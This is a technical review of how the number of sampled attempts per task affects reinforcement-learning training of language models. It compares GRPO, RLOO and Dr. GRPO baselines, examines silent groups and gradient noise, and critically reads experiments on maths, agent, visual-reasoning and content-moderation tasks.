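In every row, the success weighs seven times as much as a failure, and the eight advantages add up to zero. For this group, the three methods move the policy in the same direction but by different amounts. RLOO and plain mean subtraction always differ by the factor $n/(n-1)$, here 8/7, and changing the learning rate can compensate for that. GRPO's factor relative to mean subtraction varies from group to group. It triples the advantages when one attempt in eight succeeds but only doubles them when four do.

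*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes GRPO's divisions by $\sigma$ and by response length. Dividing by length gives each token in a failed 4,000-token response a quarter of the penalty that each token in a failed 1,000-token response receives, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. In the paper's tests on competition maths with a small Qwen model, wrong answers were much shorter without the two divisions. The length effect does not depend on sampling in groups. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, and a single-rollout system could have it too.

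### Why a group of one teaches nothing

With $n = 1$, RLOO has no other attempts to average, and its formula divides by zero. Under GRPO, the group mean equals the attempt's own reward, so the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations commonly add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid this, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even from a success.

Single-rollout training therefore needs a baseline from outside the group, such as a critic or a running estimate for each task. The average reward on the other tasks in the batch would also be valid, because it does not depend on the response being scored. But it contains no information about how hard this task is.

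### Why the expected gradient is the same for every group size

Suppose an update uses $B$ tasks with $n$ attempts at each, and the baseline $b_{ij}$ for attempt $j$ at task $i$ does not depend on that attempt. The update is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_{ij} - b_{ij})\,s_{ij}$$

Each of the $Bn$ terms has the expected value $\nabla_\theta J$, because an independent baseline adds zero on average. Their average therefore has the same expected value for any $n$. One attempt per task with a running estimate as its baseline has the same expected gradient as eight attempts per task with RLOO.

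If the baseline is the mean of the whole group, each attempt's own reward makes up $1/n$ of its baseline. The expected update then shrinks to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta J$$

as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, also state. The factor is 0 for one attempt, 0.5 for two, 0.875 for eight and 0.98 for 64. It shortens the step without turning it. An experimenter who raises $n$ from 2 to 8 and leaves the learning rate alone does, however, also lengthen the average raw gradient by 75%, which could pass for a benefit of the larger group.

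The equality holds only for a single update in which all attempts are drawn from the current policy. Two runs with different $n$ soon have different policies, and a run can lose a rare strategy even though every update is right on average. The equality also holds only when the objective is plain expected reward. Pass@k objectives, which reward a set of attempts if any of them succeeds, have a different gradient.

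### How much noise the group removes

For the leave-one-out estimator, Gong and colleagues split the expected squared error of the gradient into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \nabla_\theta J\|^2 = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{Bn} + \frac{c_3}{Bn(n-1)}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from task to task, and only more tasks can reduce its contribution. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise that remains within a task when the baseline is exact. The $c_3$ term is the error added by estimating the baseline from the other attempts, and it shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. Because this term disappears fastest, Zhou and colleagues could prove that the method approaches an "oracle" that knows the true expected reward of every task as groups grow.

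When the total number of attempts per update, $N = Bn$, stays fixed, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 n + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{n-1}\Big)$$

which is lowest at $n = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. Gong and colleagues estimated the constants partway through training on five sets of tasks, using the last few layers of Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their ratios put the best group size at about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for grade-school maths problems and 24 for a set of harder maths problems.

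The formula applies to group sizes of two or more. A single attempt per task with an exact baseline would have no $c_3$ term, so its error would be $(c_1 + c_2)/N$, lower than any group can achieve with the same budget. On the grade-school problems, the measured ratios imply an error about 13% lower than with groups of eight and about 10% lower than with the best group size. In terms of noise, the only advantage of a group of $n$ attempts over single attempts at $n$ times as many tasks is therefore that it provides a good baseline.

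The exact baseline is unknown in practice, so the comparison depends on how good the substitute is. The average squared advantage of one attempt roughly indicates how much noise that attempt adds. With 0/1 rewards, this average equals $p(1-p) + (b-p)^2$ for a fixed baseline $b$, and $p(1-p)\,n/(n-1)$ for RLOO.

| Baseline | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
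| 0.5 for every task | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Exact success probability | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| The other attempt in a group of two | 0.095 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| The other seven in a group of eight | 0.054 | 0.286 | 0.103 |

A single average over all tasks is a poor baseline when tasks differ in difficulty. On the hard task, the noise is five times as high as with no baseline. A running estimate of each task's success probability works much better. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, it adds at most 0.01 to the noise figure for an exact baseline, which makes it about as good as a group of eight. The estimate can become out of date if the task returns too seldom or the policy changes too fast.

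### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective

The division by $\sigma$ affects more than noise. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out its effect for 0/1 rewards. If $k$ of the $n$ attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}$$

Each success has a GRPO advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure has $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $s_i$ over the successes and $\bar s_-$ the average over the failures. Adding up the group gives

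$$\hat g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

The group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which GRPO divides by, is also the factor that sets the size of its update. This is called the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. For eight attempts with four successes, the factors are 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. With one success, they are 0.33 and 0.11, so the lopsided group loses much less influence relative to the even one under GRPO.

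The identity also gives the expected update on a task. Whatever the value of $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, the average of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the task's success probability. GRPO's expected update is therefore $w\,\nabla p$, with the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}$$

The same calculation without the division gives $(n-1)/n$ for every task, in agreement with the factor found above. Under GRPO the weight depends on both the difficulty of the task and the size of the group:

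| Success probability | $n = 2$ | $n = 8$ | Very large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With two attempts, dividing by $\sigma$ favours no task over any other. A group of two either has one success and one failure, with $\sigma = 0.5$, or contributes nothing, so the division just doubles every update. With eight attempts, the weight of a very hard or very easy task approaches $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and never exceeds it. In a very large group, the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

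That limiting weight is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over tasks instead of the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick credit this interpretation to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). Both averages are highest when the policy solves every task every time. Before that point, training can proceed differently under the two objectives, because a model with limited capacity and time has to improve on some tasks before others.

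Liu and colleagues consider the extra weight a defect and call it a difficulty bias. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends it as a step size that adapts to each task. In the paper's model, a task's success probability curves less sharply as the parameters change when its reward variance, $p(1-p)$, is small. A larger step is then safe, and dividing by $\sigma$ provides one. The paper's proof that this speeds up learning assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and tasks whose gradients do not overlap.

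Ge and colleagues also trained models on two sets of maths problems. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each task's own standard deviation worked better than dividing by one figure for the whole batch or not dividing at all. The gain appeared midway through training, when the tasks differed most in reward variance. For models with 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference between the three methods. The choice of method seems to matter less than the dispute over it suggests, at least on maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model can largely solve.

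The effect of this weighting on training depends on the mix of tasks. Bay and Yearick examined Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems with a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 13.9% of the total gradient without dividing by $\sigma$ and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight and a separate parameter for each of 6,000 tasks, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so most of the shift disappeared. Over 150 steps, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of tasks to 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Some of that gap may come from larger steps, because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

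A single-rollout method could also weight tasks this way by keeping an estimate $\hat p$ for each task and dividing its advantages by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Leaving out the division keeps the plain objective.

### Silent groups

A group is silent when all its attempts succeed or all fail. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Success probability | $n = 2$ | $n = 8$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 64$ |
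|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 82% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 91% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

For $n = 1$ the formula gives $p + (1-p) = 1$, which matches the earlier result that a group of one never contributes to the policy gradient.

Real training sets contain many tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates in Big-Math and calculated that 59% of groups of four would be silent, compared with 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. As a check, they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts and found that 43% were silent. They describe the 11.2% of problems on which all 64 attempts had the same result as silent at any group size. This is too pessimistic, because 64 failures in a row do not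 prove that a task is impossible. A task with a success probability of 0.01 would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, and a larger group would sometimes contain a success.

Silent groups do not bias RLOO, because its gradient estimate is correct on average with their zeros included. They do waste computation, and they also discard information if the policy could have learned from the same attempts with another baseline. With an exact baseline, successes supply $1-p$ of a task's expected gradient and failures supply $p$. On a task solved 5% of the time, failures supply only 5% of the expected gradient, so the policy would learn little from eight failures under any baseline. The same is true of eight successes on a very easy task. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards silent groups and samples other tasks in their place.

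### The group-size law

Bay and Yearick also asked how large a group must be for GRPO's expected update to come close to its large-group limit. They define the fidelity $\varphi$ as the fraction of the limit that a group of size $n$ reaches, and approximate it for large $n$:

$$\varphi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8\,n\,p(1-p)}$$

To come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the limit, a group then needs about

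$$n \ge \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

attempts. For 95% fidelity, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The rule gives 10 attempts for a task that the policy solves half the time, and about 53 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick nevertheless give the second figure as about 70. Their number comes from the exact average over all possible values of $k$, which requires 69 attempts for the hard task and 11 for the even one.

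The approximation overestimates fidelity on hard tasks because it doesn't fully account for silent groups. At a 5% success rate, about 7% of groups of 53 are still silent. The error is larger in small groups. With eight attempts at the same success rate, the approximate fidelity is 0.67 and the exact fidelity is 0.54.

The law describes how closely GRPO with a given group size resembles GRPO with a very large group, and therefore how fully the group applies the extra weight on extreme tasks. It does not give the number of attempts that a hard task needs for a correct gradient, though it is easy to misread that way. Someone who wants to maximise the plain success rate has no reason to approximate a very large group. For that goal, RLOO is unbiased with two attempts, and one attempt is enough with an independent baseline.

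### In what sense group-relative advantages are biased

The main theorem of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is compatible with all this, despite the paper's title, because it covers only groups that are not silent. For 0/1 rewards, it compares the estimated advantage $R_i - \mu$, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by $\sigma$, with the true advantage $R_i - p$. In non-silent groups, the estimate is too low on average when $p$ is below one half and too high when $p$ is above it. Yang and colleagues state that the average error over all groups, including silent ones, is zero.

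A task with a success probability of 0.05, sampled in groups of eight, shows how both can be true. A failed attempt has a true advantage of −0.05. In about 70% of cases, the other seven attempts also fail and the estimated advantage is zero. In the remaining 30%, at least one other attempt succeeds, so the group mean is at least 0.125 and the failed attempt's estimated advantage averages about −0.145. The average over all cases is −0.044, which is the true value times 7/8, a harmless factor that comes from including the attempt's own reward in the group mean. Looking only at groups with at least one success and one failure excludes the zeros and leaves a penalty that is almost three times too large.

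Yang and colleagues also show that correct answers to hard tasks get too small an advantage in these groups. In the example, a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95. Nearly all of this gap again comes from the factor of 7/8, which applies to easy and hard tasks alike. The shortfall is larger when GRPO divides by $\sigma$. With the exact mean and standard deviation, a success on this task would have an advantage of about 4.4, but no success in a group of eight can have more than 2.65, the same ceiling that limits the weight of hard tasks in small groups.

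Yang and colleagues infer from these errors that a policy learns too little from hard tasks and too much from easy ones, but this does not follow for the estimator in their main theorem. A silent group contributes zero, so averaging over only the other groups divides a task's expected update by the share of groups that are not silent. This gives hard tasks more weight. The update keeps its direction, but its size is multiplied by about 3 for a task with 5% success and by only 1.01 for one with 50%.

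Their experiments still give some reason to increase the weight of hard tasks. They built a correction that tracks the model's accuracy from batch to batch and adjusts each advantage according to how hard the task is for the current model. Adding it to GRPO and several variants improved results on five maths benchmarks. The correction gives hard tasks more weight, which could explain the gains even if the original advantages were unbiased.

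## How much do results improve with more attempts per task, from one task type to another?

In the most direct test, three small language models scored 0.02 to 0.18 higher in pass@1 on unseen maths problems after training with eight attempts per task than after training with one. The eight-attempt runs used eight times as many attempts per update, and close to half of the difference came from a better baseline. More attempts per task also helped in experiments on visual reasoning, agents and content moderation, though going beyond eight mostly added little. The smallest number of attempts per task in those experiments ranged from four to eight, so they don't measure what is lost by sampling only one.

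### Maths problems with one, eight and 64 attempts

Xie and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, which have roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used two collections of maths problems with known answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems on more topics. Each has about 7,500 training problems and a separate test set.

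They started from the minimal setting described earlier (one attempt at each of 32 tasks per update, raw 0/1 reward, no baseline) and changed one element at a time. The table gives pass@1 on the test problems, with headings showing tasks per update × attempts per task. The "first of eight" runs sampled eight attempts at each of 32 tasks per update but trained only on the first, using that attempt's GRPO advantage.

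| Model and test set | Before training | 32 × 1, raw reward | First of eight | 256 × 1 | 32 × 8 | 32 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
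| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Training on single attempts with raw reward raised pass@1 by between 0.00 and 0.60. The largest gains were all on GSM8K. Before training, Qwen and OLMo solved about a fifth of the MATH problems but almost none of the much easier GSM8K problems, probably because they didn't give their GSM8K answers in the form the checker expected. If so, much of the gain came from learning that form.

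Even so, the GSM8K runs show that single attempts can build on a very rare success. Qwen started with a success rate of about 1% on the training problems, so only about one in every three or four updates had a success among its 32 attempts. With no baseline, failures contributed nothing to the policy gradient, so the learning came from these rare successes. Learning this way is easier when many tasks reward the same habit, because a success on one problem then makes success on the others more likely. If a problem needs a solution that works only for it, successes on other problems don't help in this way.

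OLMo made no progress on MATH with single attempts, although it solved a quarter of the training problems from the start. Successes were therefore not scarce overall, but the average could combine problems it always solved with problems it never solved. Larger groups also helped little; with 64 attempts per task, it improved only from 0.19 to 0.23.

Xie and colleagues report that going from 1 to 64 attempts per task raises pass@1 by 0.04 to 0.17, but their baseline for "1" is the first-of-eight setting. Compared with the minimal setting, which makes only one attempt, using 64 times as many attempts per update raises pass@1 by 0.04 to 0.20. Most of this gain comes from the first eight attempts. Averaged over the table's six rows, pass@1 rises by about 0.09 from one attempt to eight and by another 0.03 from eight to 64.

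Extra attempts helped more on the training problems than on new ones. When LLaMA trained on 64 attempts per MATH problem instead of only the first of eight, its pass@1 rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on the training problems, but only from 0.31 to 0.37 on the test problems.

More tasks per update had a similar effect to more attempts per task. The models scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower with eight attempts at each of 128 tasks than with 64 attempts at each of 32 tasks, but the 128-task setup used half as many total attempts per update.

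The smallest differences in the table mean little. LLaMA's 0.64 with eight attempts and 0.63 with 64, for example, are effectively the same result. Chance in the evaluation alone would typically produce differences between equally good models of about 0.02 on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and 0.01 on MATH, which has 5,000. The paper also gives only one figure per setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

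### How much of the gain comes from a better baseline?

Sampling eight attempts per task instead of one gives the model more chances to find a good solution. It also gives each attempt a baseline suited to its task and averages the gradient over more attempts.

The first-of-eight runs isolate most of the effect of the baseline. The model trains only on the first attempt, so it can't learn new solutions directly from the other seven, which only improve the estimate of how good the first one was. This raised pass@1 by 0.00 to 0.10 over raw reward, with an average of 0.04. Training on all eight attempts added another 0.02 to 0.08, with an average of 0.05. For Qwen on GSM8K, pass@1 was 0.45 with raw reward, 0.48 with first-of-eight, and 0.56 with training on all eight attempts.

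The 0.04 reflects more than the baseline, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects the updates. The 0.05 includes the benefit of a less noisy gradient as well as any benefit from finding more solutions.

Xie and colleagues also kept the number of attempts per update at 256 and varied the split between tasks, from 256 attempts at one task to one attempt at each of 256 tasks. Eight attempts at each of 32 tasks was the best split or close to it for every model and dataset, and it beat single attempts at 256 tasks by 0.01 to 0.16. If the runs lasted for the same number of updates, which the paper does not specify, they also used the same total number of attempts.

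At equal skill and with the same number of attempts, single attempts reach successes on more tasks per update than groups do, so missed solutions within an update don't explain the gap. Suppose that the policy solves every task 10% of the time. Then 256 attempts contain about 26 successes on average, however they are divided. Single attempts find them on 26 different tasks, while groups of eight find at least one success on only about 18 of their 32 tasks. Single attempts can fall behind only because the algorithm learns less from what they find, or because updates between visits to a task make some solutions rarer.

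The paper doesn't state which baseline the 256 × 1 runs used, and the baseline affects what the algorithm learns. It can't have been GRPO's own, because that gives a single attempt zero advantage and the models did learn. If the runs used raw reward, part of the gap comes from having no baseline, which lowered results by up to 0.10 in the comparison with 32 tasks. The runs labelled "1" in the 1-to-64 comparison used hidden groups of eight. If the 256 × 1 runs did too, each update generated 2,048 attempts and the model still learned less than with 32 × 8, which would be much stronger evidence for groups.

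The largest gap, 0.16 for Qwen on GSM8K, is the least reliable. Qwen scored 0.40 with 256 single attempts per update but 0.45 with 32. Eight times as much data per update should not make a model worse, so the length of the run, an unsuitable learning rate or chance may have lowered the 0.40 score. In the other comparisons, the advantage of 32 × 8 ranges from 0.01 to 0.10.

A replay experiment suggests that the seven extra attempts in a group of eight help only by providing a baseline. In this variant, mentioned earlier, the model makes one new attempt at each of 32 tasks and the system compares it with seven stored ones. According to Xie and colleagues, the learning curves overlap with those of eight new attempts for all three models on both datasets. Mixing two new attempts with six stored ones, or four with four, gave the same result. If this is right, a model can get the full benefit of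 a group of eight from an eighth of the sampling.

The replay result is hard to reconcile with the first-of-eight runs. Both methods train on 32 attempts per update and compare each with seven others. The first-of-eight runs should have the better comparison, because all their attempts come from the current model. Yet Qwen reached only 0.48 on GSM8K in those runs, well below the 0.56 that replay supposedly matched. The first-of-eight results are lower than the 32 × 8 results for all six combinations of model and dataset.

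The overlap between the curves is also hard to explain at the start of training. At 32 tasks per update, one pass through GSM8K takes about 234 updates. During that pass the system has no earlier attempts to replay, so a single new attempt has zero advantage and contributes nothing to the update. Collecting seven attempts per task would take roughly 1,600 updates. The curves could overlap from the beginning only if the buffer was already full, and the paper does not describe how it would have been filled.

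Old attempts could be more useful than new ones when a model now solves a task every time but failed it on earlier visits. Eight new attempts would all succeed and form a silent group, in which every advantage is zero. One success among stored failures has a positive advantage, so the model continues to learn from it. This might explain why replay did better than first-of-eight, but the paper reports only the overlap of the curves for these runs, not their final scores.

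In larger replay runs with 256 tasks per update, the three models scored 0.58, 0.62 and 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.33, 0.33 and 0.21 on MATH, all within 0.02 of the 32 × 8 results. The paper doesn't specify the mix of new and stored attempts in these runs. If the model made one new attempt at each task, they used 256 new attempts per update, the same number as 32 × 8, and single attempts with a remembered baseline did about as well as groups. Raising the number of tasks per update to 2,048 added only another 0.01 to 0.05 to the scores.

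In these experiments, single attempts with raw reward did worse than groups of eight on the problems tested, and a better baseline recovered a substantial part of the difference. The experiments don't establish whether missed solutions account for any of the rest. A cleaner test would compare single attempts and groups using equally good baselines and the same total number of attempts, and count how many tasks each run learns to solve. Hou and colleagues and Bai and colleagues came closer to such a test by pairing single attempts with a critic.

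### Why most group-size experiments say little about a single attempt

Most other researchers who vary the number of attempts per task use GRPO or a method derived from it. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. This happens more often with smaller groups and always with a group of one, so these comparisons cannot usefully include single attempts. Extending a GRPO curve down to $n = 1$ would predict no learning at all.

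Methods designed for one rollout avoid this by taking their baseline from a critic or a running estimate. A gain between four and eight attempts shows how much small groups reduce GRPO's performance, but it can't be extrapolated to those methods.

### Agents and visual reasoning: small gains after eight attempts

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts per task, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In three of the five tasks, an agent acts over many turns: it does household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), carries out longer science experiments (ScienceWorld), or buys products in a simulated online shop (WebShop). The other two are sets of maths problems. The scores below are average rewards with GRPO.

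| Task | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.788 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.332 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| WebShop | 0.588 | 0.620 | 0.628 |
| Math500 | 0.334 | 0.367 | 0.374 |
| DAPO maths problems | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.128 |

In these results, long agent tasks gained about as much from extra attempts as Math500 did, although one might expect them to need more because there are more ways to go wrong and more strategies to find. Going from four to eight attempts added 0.032 to 0.038 to the score on the agent tasks and 0.033 on Math500. Going from eight to 16 added less than 0.01 everywhere. On the DAPO problems, the hardest for this model, going from four to eight added less in absolute terms but still raised the score by 14%.

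These differences are small compared with others in the same paper. In its main results, GRPO with eight attempts scores 0.720 on ALFWorld, but it scores 0.780 here in what appears to be the same setting. On GSM8K, GRPO's score rose from 0.474 to 0.712 when the system refreshed the attempt-generating copy of the model every 20 updates instead of after each one. Variation this large could easily hide a gain of 0.03 from larger groups, although the gain's consistency across five tasks is some evidence that it is real.

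Shi and colleagues did not test one attempt per task, and they do not say that they kept the total number of attempts equal across group sizes. They describe larger groups as needing more compute, which suggests that the totals were not equal. On ALFWorld, each GRPO update spent about 406 seconds generating attempts and about 88 training on them, so most of the time a larger group takes is spent on sampling.

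Changing how the model made its attempts helped more than adding attempts. In R3L, the method the paper introduces, half of the attempts are ordinary. For the other half, the model reviews an earlier attempt, identifies where it went wrong and retries from that point. R3L also gives successful attempts more weight in the update. With a group size of four, it scored 0.886 on ALFWorld, while GRPO with 16 attempts scored 0.788.

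Accuracy on visual reasoning levels off in a similar way. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 39,000 questions that combine text and images, such as geometry problems with diagrams. Their method builds on DAPO and concentrates each update on the tokens that depend most on the image. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.5% with five attempts per question, 57.5% with eight, 57.4% with 12 and 57.7% with 16.

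Huang and colleagues did not keep the total number of attempts equal across group sizes or test a single attempt per question. All runs made two passes through the questions, or about 390,000 attempts with groups of five and 1.25 million with groups of 16. More than tripling the number of attempts therefore added 1.2 percentage points. By comparison, replacing GRPO with the new method at eight attempts per question added 4.4 points.

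Results on individual benchmarks differ somewhat from the average. On MMK12, a set of school maths problems with images, accuracy rose with each increase in attempts, from 80.7% with five to 84.2% with 16. On MMMU-Pro, which covers college-level questions in many subjects, it rose from 36.8% with five attempts to 37.9% with eight, then fell to 37.0% with 16.

The training recipe may also make small groups look better than they are. It uses DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose attempts all get the same reward, and small groups need replacing more often. The run with five attempts per question therefore probably generated more attempts than its nominal total, so some of the disadvantage of small groups shows up as extra sampling instead of lower accuracy.

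### Can longer training replace larger groups?

A fair comparison for a larger group is a longer run with a smaller group, since both use more attempts. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence from search agents, which answer questions by looking up passages from Wikipedia. Its main experiments use groups of five attempts. The full method alternates GRPO with a second stage, in which the model learns from the search queries of its own successful attempts. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44.0% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks.

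GRPO alone reached 42.6% over the same three rounds. When Liang and colleagues ran GRPO for as many updates as the full method used, its accuracy peaked at 42.7% and then fell, so the extra updates with five attempts per question added almost nothing. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Huang and colleagues' DAPO run stayed at 55.0% when they trained it for 17 hours instead of 15.5.

Neither experiment shows whether larger groups would have helped at that point. The *BroRL* run described earlier began to improve again after its group size rose from 16 to 512, which suggests that larger groups sometimes can help, though each update takes much more compute.

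Redirecting the same number of attempts takes less compute than adding more. After each round, Liang and colleagues drop the questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts, because these form silent groups. Without this step, the full method reached 43.2% instead of 44.0%. The starting model also matters. Starting a new GRPO round from a model that had kept 86% of its randomness in choosing tokens, measured by entropy, led to 43.7%. Starting from one that had kept only 69% led to 43.2%, although that model was more accurate at the outset.

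### Content moderation: a large gain that may have other causes

The steepest improvement appears in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a 2025 Meta paper by Liu, Lu and colleagues. They trained models to decide whether a post breaks a written policy, given the post, the policy and information about the account. They varied the number of GRPO attempts per example from 8 to 128 on two moderation tasks.

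| Moderation task | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The Task 1 score rose from 17% with eight attempts to 65% with 64, while the Task 2 score levelled off at 32 attempts. The paper doesn't name the metric for these figures, but several of its other results use recall at 90% precision. If these figures use the same metric, they give the share of violations the model catches when it flags posts strictly enough for 90% of the flagged posts to be real violations.

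Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to more reliable comparisons between attempts. The extra attempts are unlikely to have helped by finding right answers the model would otherwise miss, because there are only two possible verdicts. Task 1 seems to offer few useful comparisons. When they sampled six verdicts per example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the verdicts differed on only 61 of 677 training examples. Training on those 61 alone gave about the same accuracy as training on all 677. A larger group is more likely to contain both verdicts, which could make a big difference on a task where the model usually gives the same one. However, the full reward also scores format, length and reasoning, so a group whose verdicts agree can still provide a training signal.

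Batch size may explain much of the jump instead. In a separate experiment on Task 1, raising the batch from 128 samples to 1,024 increased recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. If the number of examples per update stayed fixed, larger groups also meant much larger batches. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the batch size or the total number of attempts constant, and they did not test one attempt per task.

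Recall at 90% precision can also change sharply without any change in what the model has learned. On a third task, the same model's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.59 when it gave a first verdict, reviewed the evidence and then gave a final verdict. The evaluators took its confidence from the final verdict. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on one cut-off, rose only from 0.77 to 0.89. Part of the improvement on Task 1 could likewise come from better-graded confidence. The drop from 0.65 to 0.55 at 128 attempts may be noise, since other Task 1 results in the paper have uncertainties of about ±0.1.

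### Control tasks: larger groups of unlike attempts

Larger groups can also do worse. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to standard control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid walk. They gave every run one million simulation steps and repeated each setting ten times. Smaller groups outperformed larger ones, even after the researchers controlled for how often the policy was updated.

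These groups differ from those in language-model training. There is no prompt to repeat, so de Oliveira and colleagues grouped episodes from parallel simulations, which can start from different states. An episode may then score above the group's average because it had an easier start. This is like judging a language model's answer to one maths question against its answers to other questions. More episodes of this kind are not more attempts at the same task, so the result is not evidence against repeated attempts.

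The study did include one method that needs no group, PPO with a critic. It compares each episode with the critic's predictions, so it can learn from a single episode per starting state. It clearly outperformed GRPO and every other method without a critic on all the problems except CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated. GRPO did about as well as simpler baselines, such as a moving average of past rewards. The critic also predicts reward from every intermediate state, whereas GRPO gives all the steps of an episode the same advantage. PPO's lead may therefore come from identifying which actions helped as well as from better estimating how hard each starting state was.

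## With a fixed sampling budget, is it better to try more tasks or to try each task more often?

With a small sampling budget, a few attempts per task and frequent updates work best. With a larger budget, more attempts per task give better results, up to a limit that depends on the model and the tasks. These findings come from experiments with at least four attempts per task, and there is less evidence on single attempts at an equal budget. In one direct comparison, single attempts with a critic beat several attempts per task when each update used few attempts in total, and matched them when it used many.

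### The IsoCompute experiments

For *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues trained language models on maths problems with GRPO, using about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 processors. They varied how they divided the total number of attempts, $C = B \times n \times M$, between tasks per update ($B$), attempts per task ($n$) and updates ($M$). Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and smaller sets used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

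They sorted the problems by how often the Qwen2.5 model solved them in 16 attempts before training. The easy set has 6,000 problems with success rates between 30% and 60%. The hard set has 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts. They varied the group size from 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem and the number of problems per update from 32 to 1,024. They capped the total attempts per update at 65,536 for easy problems and 16,384 for hard ones.

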